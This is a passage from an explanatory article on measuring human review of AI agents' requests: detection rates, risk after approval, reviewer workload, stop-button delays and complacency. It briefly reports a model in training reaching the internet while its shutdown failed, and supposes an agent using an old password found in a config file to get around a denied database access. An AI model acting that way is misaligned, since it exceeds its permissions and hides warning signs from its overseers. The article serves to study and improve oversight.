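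They are also imprecise. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the rise from 1.26 to 1.77 runs from about zero to 1.06.

These calculations all require an answer key. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can score how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. The same is true of harm. If experts disagree about whether a proposed change was authorised, a reviewer's d′ partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the key.

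### Risk after approval

Sensitivity describes the reviewer. The person who depends on the approval step usually wants to know something else, namely how likely an approved action is to be harmful. The answer depends on the base rate of harm as well as on the two rates:

risk after approval = harmful requests approved ÷ all requests approved

If 1% of requests are harmful, reviewers using the conventional prompt would approve 55 of the 100 harmful requests in every 10,000 and 9,075 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The risk that an approved request is harmful would be 55/9,130, or 0.60%. With the ledger, they would approve 24.2 harmful and 8,497.5 harmless requests, and the risk would be 24.2/8,521.7, or 0.28%. A reviewer who rubber-stamps all 10,000 leaves the risk at 1%. Refusing 5% of requests at random also leaves it at 1%, because 95 harmful requests remain among 9,500.

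When harm is rare, the risk after approval can be approximated by multiplying the base rate by a single ratio. The ratio is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves divided by the share of harmless requests approved. It is 55.0/91.7, or 0.60, for the conventional prompt and 24.2/85.8, or 0.28, for the ledger. A ratio of 1 means that approval is nominal, because it leaves the risk unchanged. A team that does not know its base rate can still say that approval removes about 40% of the risk with the conventional prompt and 72% with the ledger.

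With the ledger, reviewers approve fewer harmful actions but also refuse more harmless ones. The engineer with six agents answers 960 requests a day, of which an average of 9.6 are harmful. At the experiment's rates, about 5.3 harmful actions a day would get through with the conventional prompt and 2.3 with the ledger. The engineer would also refuse 79 harmless requests a day with the conventional prompt and 135 with the ledger. With either prompt, only about one refusal in 20 would stop a harmful action.

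Few engineers would keep that up, which is one reason to doubt that the experiment's rates would hold in ordinary work. The even split of harmful and harmless requests probably also makes the volunteers' performance look better than it would be on the job. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, in which repeated prompts dull people's attention, to become the main danger when violations are rare.

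A shift in the criterion alone could cancel the benefit of the better prompt. Suppose reviewers with the ledger kept their sensitivity of 1.77 but, being used to harmless requests, refused only 2% of them. Their catch rate would fall from 75.8% to 39%, and the risk after approval would be about 0.63%, slightly worse than the 0.60% for the conventional prompt in the experiment. The figures of 0.60% and 0.28% show what these reviewers might achieve if the rarity of harmful requests did not change their behavior, and are probably too optimistic.

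### How much uncertainty the decision removes

Risk after approval covers only the requests that the reviewer approved. Mutual information, a measure from information theory, also covers those the reviewer rejected. It is the average amount by which learning the reviewer's decision reduces uncertainty about whether a request was harmful. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains the same measure for medical tests, where the result reduces uncertainty about whether a patient has a disease.

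The calculation starts with surprise. If an event has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit. At a 1% base rate, discovering that a request is harmful has a surprise of 6.64 bits, and discovering that it is harmless only 0.0145 bits. Entropy, written H, is the average surprise:

H(harm) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.0808 bits

This is a small number because someone who guesses "harmless" every time is rarely surprised. A perfect reviewer would remove all of it, and a rubber stamp none. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after the decision:

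I(harm; decision) = H(harm) − H(harm | decision)

With the conventional prompt, 91.3% of requests end in approval, and 0.60% of those are harmful, which leaves 0.0531 bits of uncertainty about each. The other 8.7% end in refusal. Of those 5.2% are harmful, and because that is much further from certainty, 0.2937 bits remain. The weighted average is

0.913 × 0.0531 + 0.087 × 0.2937 = 0.0740 bits

So the reviewer's decision removes 0.0808 − 0.0740 = 0.0068 bits, or about 8% of the original uncertainty. With the ledger, the best of the four prompts, 0.0671 bits of uncertainty remain, so the decision removes 0.0137 bits, or about 17%.

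Benish also explains how to calculate the information in a single result using relative entropy, which compares the probabilities before and after that result. An approval carries 0.0013 bits with the conventional prompt and 0.0052 bits with the ledger, about four times as much. A refusal carries about 0.06 bits with either. Approvals carry so little because the action was already likely to be harmless, and an approval doesn't change that probability much.

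Mutual information summarizes the whole table in one number, but that number depends on the base rate of harmful requests. With the experiment's mix of half harmful and half harmless requests, the same reviewers remove 13% and 30% of the uncertainty instead of 8% and 17%. Comparisons between teams therefore need a common base rate. Casagrande and colleagues describe how heart disease researchers averaged the measure over every possible prevalence to deal with this dependence. For agents, this would give weight to situations that hardly any team faces, such as a stream in which 90% of requests are harmful.

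The measure also doesn't account for the direction of the decision. A reviewer who approved every harmful request and refused every harmless one would remove all of the uncertainty, because an observer could reverse the answers. Nor does the measure account for the stakes. In Benish's example, learning that a patient with an even chance of survival has died provides one bit of information, the same as learning that a coin came up heads. A deleted database and a misnamed file count the same if both meet the definition of harmful.

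### How much of the outcome comes from the person

The measures so far ask whether the reviewer's decision depends on harm. One can also ask how much the reviewer influences what happens at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of this influence, which they call comparative causal responsibility:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

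Z is the action finally taken, and Y is everything the automation contributes, from the information it gathers to the option it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The ratio is the share of the outcome's variation that the automation does not determine. It is 0 if the person always follows the automation and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

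The arithmetic is the same as for mutual information, but with a different pair of variables. Theil's coefficient, named after the statistician Henri Theil, is the share of uncertainty about one variable that knowing another removes. The 8% and 17% above are its values for harm, given the decision. Responsibility is 1 minus the coefficient for the outcome, given the automation.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. The machine and the operator observe different properties of each object, and each of the two has its own d′. The operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how reliable the machine is. In the main example, a fifth of the objects are real targets, and the operator and the machine use the same values for the possible outcomes.

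Under these conditions the operator's share is often low. It falls below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when the ratio exceeds three. In these cases the operator can always overrule the machine but rarely has a good reason to. When the two are equally able, the share ranges from about 40% to 80%, and is higher if both are poor. It also rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh errors differently, because the operator then has reason to go against the machine's advice.

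If we ignore time, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise an attack (level 5 on the scale of automation) or can only abort it (level 6). Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person may have final authority over a decision and contribute almost nothing to it.

However, a higher share is not necessarily better. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged whether an item was defective from the height of a rectangle, while a red or green square showed how a machine had classified it. The researchers set each student's d′ at 1.0 or 2.3 by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with a machine of each quality.

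The model predicted the students' share fairly well in most conditions, but not when weak students worked with the strong machine. Their share was 46%, when a rational person's would have been 12%, because they relied too much on their own judgment. Their combined d′ was 2.0, lower than the machine's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to copy the machine's answer.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic task. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. When the system was right 90% of the time, the participants were right 81% of the time. By the last block of recordings, the researchers had made the system wrong every time, but the participants were still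 right 58% of the time. Departing from the advice therefore lowered their accuracy at the start and greatly raised it at the end.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for success. People using the system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Their participants met neither standard consistently, doing worse than the system when it was reliable and worse than unaided people when it was unreliable. A measure of influence cannot show whether either standard is met, because it does not include the correct answer.

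This limit is severe for approval steps. Suppose a monitoring program flags 10% of an agent's requests as risky, and the reviewer refuses half of the flagged requests and 1% of the others. The reviewer's share of the outcome is 53%, whether the refused requests were harmful or harmless, because the calculation uses only the flags and the refusals. A reviewer who ignored the flags and decided each request by tossing a coin would score 100%.

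The measure is even weaker without a monitoring program. An agent that asks for approval has always proposed the action, so if Y records only that fact, Y never varies and knowing it removes no uncertainty about Z. H(Z | Y) then equals H(Z), and the ratio is 1 for any reviewer who gives both answers, even one who refuses only once in a thousand requests. For a reviewer who never refuses, both entropies are zero and the ratio is undefined.

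Recording more detail in Y creates the opposite problem. If Y contains the full text of each request, a careful reviewer who always refuses commands that would delete customer data and approves the rest has a share of 0, because the text completely determines the outcome. The same decisions can therefore score 1 or 0, depending on how the analyst describes the machine's contribution.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, partly address the gap between influence and good judgment. Entropy needs many repetitions, so it cannot assess a single decision after an accident. They propose one measure of how much the person contributed to the information behind that decision, and another of how reasonable the chosen action was. Reasonableness is calculated by comparing the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best available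 one, given what the person knew. It equals 1 for the best action and falls towards 0 as the choice gets worse.

That is a fairer way to judge an individual reviewer than by the outcome, but a good score doesn't mean the approval step works. In the invoice case, the prompt left out both the user's restriction and the source of the data, so approving the transfer could be entirely reasonable, and the data would still leave the company. The score also depends on the numbers an investigator assigns to good and bad outcomes, so doubling all of them changes the score.

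### Which measure answers which question

The table applies the measures to five reviewers, all at a base rate of 1%. It assumes that the agent's only contribution was to propose the action. The last reviewer is the discerning colleague, who refuses 80% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | d′ | Risk after approval | Uncertainty removed | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
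| Approves everything | 99.0% | 0 | 1.00% | 0% | undefined |
| Refuses 5% at random | 94.1% | 0 | 1.00% | 0% | 1 |
| Conventional prompt | 91.2% | 1.26 | 0.60% | 8% | 1 |
| Ledger | 85.7% | 1.77 | 0.28% | 17% | 1 |
| Discerning colleague | 97.8% | 2.90 | 0.21% | 45% | 1 |

Comparing d′ shows whether a new prompt or training course has made reviewers more discerning, and reporting c beside it shows whether they have only become stricter. Risk after approval, calculated with a base rate from the system in question, is the measure to use for deciding whether an approved action is safe enough to run. Mutual information measures how much a decision reveals about harm on average, across both approvals and refusals, and is useful for comparing whole approval steps at the same base rate.

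The responsibility measure shows whether a person has any influence that the machine does not already account for. It is useful when a monitoring program recommends a decision and the reviewer may just be repeating it. A score near 0 is then a reason to look closer, but only the catch rate and the false refusal rate can show whether the reviewer's influence stops any harm.

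## Calculating whether the reviewer has time to review

A reviewer who can tell harmful requests from harmless ones still needs time to do so. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers spent a median of 16.3 seconds per request with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the ledger prompt, where they caught the most harm. Before testing anyone, a team can calculate from the tempo of requests whether its reviewers will have that much time.

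The basic quantity is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up:

utilisation = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

The engineer with six coding agents receives 120 requests an hour. With the conventional prompt, utilisation is 120 × 16.3 ÷ 3,600, or 54%. The last column of the table gives the tempo at which reviewing would fill the whole hour.

| Prompt | Median time per request | Utilisation at 120 requests an hour | Requests an hour at 100% |
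|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional description | 16.3 s | 54% | 221 |
| With exact details | 23.4 s | 78% | 154 |
| With instructions and log | 38.6 s | 129% | 93 |
| Ledger | 33.2 s | 111% | 108 |

With the log or the ledger, an hour's requests take more than an hour to review. Even with no other work to do, the engineer can't keep up while using either prompt as the volunteers did.

These figures are approximate. Utilisation depends on the mean time per request, but Hossain and colleagues report medians, and a few long deliberations can raise the mean well above the median. The calculation also leaves out the time reviewers spend switching from other work and back. But an engineer who knows the project may read faster than a volunteer, and mostly harmless requests may take less time than a set in which half are harmful. A team should therefore time its own reviewers while they read ordinary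 requests carefully, and use the mean.

The averaging period also matters, because an average over a whole day can hide an hour with more requests than the engineer has time to review. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, a 2019 survey, defines utilisation over a chosen period and describes a variant that gives recent work more weight. If all six agents ask for approval at once, an engineer who spends 33.2 seconds on each request reaches the last one after 166 seconds, however quiet the rest of the day is.

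### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use similar arithmetic to estimate how many machines one person can control, a number they call fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, set out the standard formula. Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. Then

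fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, a person can help three others while one runs, so the fan-out is four.

For a coding agent, neglect time is how long it works between receiving one answer and making its next request, and interaction time is how long the reviewer spends on a request. Each of the six agents sends a request every 180 seconds. With the conventional prompt, the reviewer spends about 16 of those seconds on the request and the agent works for the other 164, which gives a fan-out of 164 ÷ 16.3 + 1, or about 11 agents. With the ledger, the fan-out for the same agents is 5.9, slightly below the engineer's six.

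Fan-out is the number of agents at which utilisation reaches 100%, assuming that every agent gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell argue that this makes the formula too generous. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two machines need help together, one of them waits in a queue. A machine may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to a loss of situation awareness. They add both delays to the interaction time:

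fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + time unnoticed) + 1

If each ledger request waits 20 seconds behind other requests and another 40 seconds while the engineer looks at a different window, the fan-out falls from 5.9 to 164 ÷ 93.2 + 1, or 2.8.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The easier session had seven events that required a change of plan, and the harder one had 13. Problems that the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the delays lowered the estimated number of drones that one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the design of the software. The reduction was smallest when the computer armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

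One design meant to prevent overload made it worse. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. Mitchell and colleagues, reporting on the same simulation, found that this design produced the worst performance of the four they tested. A dashboard for managing approval requests could have the same effect, since using it takes time away from reviewing the requests.

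The percentages are rough because only three people used each design. Queueing time also depends on the number of machines, so delays measured with four drones will not predict the delays with eight. A neglected drone may fly into danger, whereas a coding agent at an approval step does nothing until it gets an answer. The delay slows the agent's work but causes no harm unless it leads the reviewer to hurry.

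### Where the 70% limit comes from

A reviewer can't plan to be busy 100% of the time, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is

utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average review time

The wait is as long as one review at 50% utilisation, 2.3 times as long at 70%, and nine times as long at 90%. The model overestimates the wait for six agents, since an agent that is already waiting sends no further requests, but it still shows why a team needs to leave some of the reviewer's time free.

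The usual limit on utilisation is 70%, and it comes largely from research on military operators. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, and participants redirected them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that utilisation above 70% predicts a significant drop in performance, and suggested that the figure might apply to other kinds of supervision. They noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead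 of 10 or 11.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in support of the 70% limit, including the missile experiment. But they call utilisation a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction. An engineer who spends 36 minutes of an hour on two long scripts has the same utilisation as one who spends that time on 130 short prompts, although the second changes tasks far more often.

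Later research supports the general idea better than it supports the 70% limit. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models an operator who is more likely to ignore a request after a busy period. It also cites work in which a heavy workload makes people slower at each task, which would make utilisation rise faster than the tempo. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), a designer can adjust the time allowed for each task to control the quality of the decision, and the rest between tasks to control utilisation. Its model prescribes a rest whenever utilisation exceeds a threshold. Both papers assume that workload affects performance and work out how a system should respond, so neither is independent evidence for a limit of 70%.

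*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), on the supervision of delivery drones, points out a weakness in the experimental evidence: most results come from highly simplified and controlled studies. The number of machines a person supervises can also be a misleading measure of how many they can handle. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and co-workers in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

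The studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite are all from before 2008, so none of them involved people approving the requests of language-model agents. Hossain and colleagues did study such approvals but varied the prompt, not the tempo. For an approval step, then, 70% is a planning figure borrowed from other work. Applied to the running example, it gives these limits:

| Prompt | Requests an hour at 70% | Agents at 70% |
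|---|---|---|
| Conventional description | 155 | 7 |
| With exact details | 108 | 5 |
| With instructions and log | 65 | 3 |
| Ledger | 76 | 4 |

The number of agents is 70% of the fan-out, rounded down, with no allowance for waiting. Only the conventional prompt, the least informative of the four, fits six agents and 120 requests an hour. If the true limit were 80%, the prompt with exact details would fit too. The log and the ledger would not fit under any limit, so the doubts about the 70% figure don't affect those two results.

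### What reviewers give up when the queue grows

The reviewer cannot sustain a utilisation of 111%. The agents may wait for approval, which would slow their requests to a rate the reviewer can handle. With the ledger and a 70% limit on utilisation, the engineer would answer 76 requests an hour instead of 120, and the agents would complete 37% fewer actions that need approval. This protects the quality of the review, but the team presumably runs six agents to get the work done quickly.

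If the engineer keeps up with all 120 requests at 70% utilisation, each one gets 21 seconds. That is 37% less time than the volunteers spent with the ledger and 46% less than they spent with the log. The engineer has to skip something, probably the parts of the prompt that take longest to read, such as the user's restrictions and the history of the file. An engineer who reads only the description of the action is in effect using the conventional prompt.

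The engineer could also read some requests properly and approve the rest unread. At 70% utilisation, the engineer has time to read 76 of every 120 requests, or 63%. If harmful requests are as common among the unread ones, the catch rate falls from the ledger's 75.8% to 48%, and the false refusal rate from 14.2% to 9%. Both are close to the results with the conventional prompt. At a base rate of 1%, the risk after approval would be 0.57%, compared with 0.60% for the conventional prompt and 0.28% for the ledger with enough time. The pace of requests would remove almost all the benefit of the better prompt. An engineer who can pick out the riskier requests at a glance would do better.

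People who supervise machines sometimes approve actions without checking them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap in which operators accepted or rejected plans proposed for four, six or eight combat drones. The operators got used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct. Under higher levels of automation, the drones attacked more objects that were not targets. Dunlap's final design allowed only four drones per operator.

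Reviewers can also reduce the number of prompts by choosing "yes to all similar commands". Utilisation then falls and looks healthier because the calculation excludes the actions that run without review. A team calculating utilisation should therefore also count the actions that ran under these standing permissions.

Under management by exception, a request that the reviewer doesn't reach in time counts as approved. More than half of the volunteers' decisions with the ledger took longer than 30 seconds, the time allowed for a veto in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. At that pace, most vetoes would come too late even without a queue. The US Army's Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds, less than the median time for even the conventional prompt. During the Iraq War, Patriot units shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to Cummings,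 Bruni and colleagues, confusing displays and poor training also contributed.

The same review compares how many vehicles one person could control in different experiments. The number converged on four or five with management by consent, and rose to between eight and 12 only when designers introduced management by exception. The comparison is loose, because the studies had no common measure of performance and the review assigned the levels of automation afterwards. Operators could control more vehicles because each one needed fewer decisions from them, so the higher number does not mean that they considered twice as many decisions.

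### Stopping an agent that does not wait

Some teams respond to a high tempo by letting the agent act freely while a person watches with a stop button. The reviewer's speed then no longer limits the agent, and what matters is how much the agent does before it stops:

actions before the stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

Multiplying by the average harm per action gives the total harm, provided that the rate and the harm per action stay constant.

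A trading failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows how large this number can become. Knight's system was an automated order router, not an AI agent, and nobody had to approve its orders. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which the company neither admitted nor denied the findings. A technician installing new software had missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept sending orders for customer requests that it had already filled. From 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 for every second of delay.

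Knight lost time at each stage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the applicable limits, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to find the fault while the system was still trading.

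Knight's staff then increased the action rate while attempting a repair. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code as well. The formula underestimates the harm in such cases because it assumes that the operators don't make matters worse during the delay.

AI developers have recently worked on the last stage, the time to halt. In September 2026, a model OpenAI was training gained access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

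In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the system refuses a job's next request for model output, and that the delay occurs because stored permissions take time to expire. If the control system fails, it refuses all such requests. At Knight's average trading rate, 35 seconds would have allowed about 52,000 trades and, if losses had built up evenly, a loss of about $6 million.

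But the 35 seconds do not include noticing or deciding. SecurityWeek describes a monitoring scheme at an AI developer in which staff who receive a high-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If noticing took 15 minutes, deciding took 30 minutes and halting took 35 seconds, the total would be about 45 and a half minutes, which is as long as Knight's disaster lasted. Halting accounts for about 1% of that time, so doing it faster would achieve little. Letting the monitoring software pause a job without waiting for a person, as OpenAI's system can, would remove the largest part of the delay.

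If the engineer overseeing the six coding agents replaces approval with a stop button and checks the logs every ten minutes, a harmful action goes unnoticed for five minutes on average. If deciding what to do takes another minute and halting the agent takes ten seconds, the total delay is 370 seconds. An agent that takes one consequential action every three minutes would take about two more in that time.

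Whether that is acceptable depends on what one action can do. If the first action deletes a database that has no backup, stopping the agent six minutes later does not restore it. A single command can also start a script that sends ten emails a second, or 3,700 by the time the engineer intervened, and stopping the model's output might not stop the script. The action rate in the formula should therefore be the rate at which effects occur in the outside world, which a team has to measure from its own logs. Counting the agent's commands can give a figure that is far too low, as counting orders would have at Knight, where 212 orders became 4 million trades.

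### When the tempo makes approval nominal

The experiment measured how long people took to decide, which may have been longer than they needed. An engineer who answers 120 ledger prompts in an hour is faster than the volunteers but may not have approved blindly. To show that approval must be a formality, a team needs to know the shortest time in which a competent reviewer can still tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

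The matched pairs of prompts from the audit can provide this. The team shows fresh pairs to people who know the work, with a shorter time limit in each round, until they refuse the harmful versions no more often than the harmless ones. The shortest limit at which they still succeed is the minimum review time. The number of requests that a reviewer can examine in an hour is then

capacity = seconds available for review per hour ÷ minimum review time

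If the tempo exceeds this capacity and the reviewer still answers every request, some approvals must be nominal. Their share is at least 1 − capacity ÷ tempo, assuming that the reviewer approves every request there is no time to examine. Suppose each request needs at least 10 seconds and the engineer can spend 70% of each hour, or 2,520 seconds, on reviews. The capacity is then 252 requests an hour. At 120 requests an hour, the engineer has time to examine them all. At 500, at least 49.6% go through unexamined, and at 2,520, at least 90% do. If the engineer gives every request the same amount of time, all approvals become nominal above 252 requests an hour, because no request gets the 10 seconds it needs.

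Training and motivation can't change this unless they shorten the minimum review time. Software can check actions much faster than people can. The program Hossain and colleagues built to check an agent's actions against the user's restrictions took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, although it missed some violations.

When the reviewer has enough time for the volume of requests, approval may be substantive, but the calculation cannot show that it is. At 120 requests an hour, the conventional prompt took up only 54% of the engineer's time, yet volunteers using it still approved more than half of the harmful requests. A reviewer with enough time may also spend it on something else.

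## Judging how far automation has cut the reviewer off from the work

A reviewer can have time to read a prompt carefully and still be unable to judge the request. Suppose one of the six coding agents asks to delete a database table called sessions_old, and the prompt correctly states that nothing in the project uses it. The engineer ought to refuse, because another team's billing report uses the table once a month. Someone who had worked on the database by hand would probably know that, but an engineer who has spent months answering prompts may not. No prompt can include everything an experienced person would think of.

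Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class work as out of the loop when automation has removed the operator from direct, real-time control. They include the job of accepting or rejecting a computer's actions, which is what a reviewer does at an approval step. The job can also take reviewers further out of the loop, to the point where they no longer understand the situation well enough, or no longer have enough skill, to step in.

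Reviewers can lose track of what is happening, stop checking what the agent proposes, or lose the skill to recognise a mistake. They can lose track within minutes, though reading the log may be enough to catch up. They tend to stop checking after a run of good requests. Skill fades over months and is the hardest of the three to recover. A senior engineer just back from lunch has the skill but doesn't know what the agent has been doing, while a trainee who has followed one agent all morning may still be unable to recognise its mistakes.

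### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for a person's grasp of what is happening. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) gives Endsley's three-part definition: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An engineer reviewing an agent's actions would need to know which files the agent has changed, what problem it is working on, and what it is likely to request next.

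In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and a co-worker tested how automation affects this awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. There were five levels of automation, in which participants decided unaided, decided with the system's advice, approved the system's choice before it took effect, could veto that choice, or left the decision to the system. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. They generally took longer after working with more automation, and slower decisions went with lower awareness. These effects were smaller at the intermediate levels than under full automation. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that participants had gone from working out an answer to passively taking one in.

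This is mildly encouraging for approval steps, since approval before action was one of the intermediate levels. But the participants knew that the expert system had failed, whereas a reviewer has to notice the failure before recovering from it, because a harmful request looks like any other.

Kaber and Endsley divided the work more finely, using ten levels of their own. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre. In some trials the automation failed without warning, and the students had to do everything by hand for a minute. In others the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. The students eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and did worse when they and the computer worked out the options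 together.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that students recovered better from failures when they still helped carry out the task, but that their awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options. Leaving one decision to the computer may give a person more attention for everything else. The engineer with six agents probably gains little from this, because the other five agents take up the attention that the first one frees.

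### Ceasing to check

A reviewer can know exactly what an agent is doing and still not examine its requests. Researchers use two overlapping terms for this. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is relying on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads people to miss problems the machine did not flag and to follow its incorrect advice.

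Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency in 1993 with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for another. Volunteers caught 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The complacency disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, so it seems to depend on having other work to do.

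Approval steps usually combine both conditions, since the reviewer has other work and the agent's requests are nearly always harmless. The exact rates will not carry over, because the simulated system missed one fault in eight even in its more reliable periods, whereas only one request in 100 is harmful in the running example. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent that makes an occasional obvious mistake may get more careful reviews than one that hardly ever does. Hawley and colleagues cite supporting research by Rovira and co-workers, in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed.

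Warning systems can produce the same effect. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit because the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly. Only one person on board survived. Kaber and Endsley report that the crew relied on an automatic warning for this error, and that the warning failed to sound. A team that adds a monitoring program to flag risky requests should expect some reviewers to treat the absence of a flag as a reason to approve.

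Designers have often tried to keep operators alert by requiring them to keep a log, but Hawley and colleagues point out that operators can write the entries without thinking about what they mean. An approval step has the same weakness, since approval is also a log entry that a reviewer can make without thinking about the action.

### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why these problems get worse as machines get better. It is still the usual starting point, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents.

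Bainbridge observes that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. To check this, the operator must know what correct behaviour looks like. If engineers could specify correct behaviour completely, a computer could check it faster and more reliably than a person. The operator is therefore most useful in the cases nobody specified, which take the most knowledge and judgment.

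Automation also removes the practice that builds this knowledge. Bainbridge suggested that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and asked how their successors would learn those skills. The same question applies to software teams. An engineer who wrote code for ten years before using an agent can judge its proposals against that experience, but someone who started with agents may not be able to.

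Finally, a good controller can hide the signs of a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot used the rudder to keep the aircraft steady, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

A coding agent can do something similar without any intent to deceive. Suppose it gets an error because it lacks access to a database, finds a password in an old configuration file and uses it. The engineer later sees a routine request to update some records. The error would have been the best warning, but the agent worked around it several steps earlier.

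Bainbridge identifies ways supervision can fail but does not measure how often it fails or when in the work the risk rises most.

### Costs when the machine chooses the action

The most systematic attempt to measure those costs is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Its main conclusion was that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall.

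Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked the conditions by how much the machine did, ranked them again by how well people performed, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
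|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

For workload, a negative correlation means that people found the work easier. The averages obscure considerable differences between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

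The analysts then looked at six experiments in which automation went from only gathering or analysing information, with the person choosing the action, to also choosing or recommending the action. In this group, the correlation with performance during normal operation rose to +0.68, and the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The analysts suggest that choosing an action helps people keep the situation in mind in a way that receiving the machine's choice does not.

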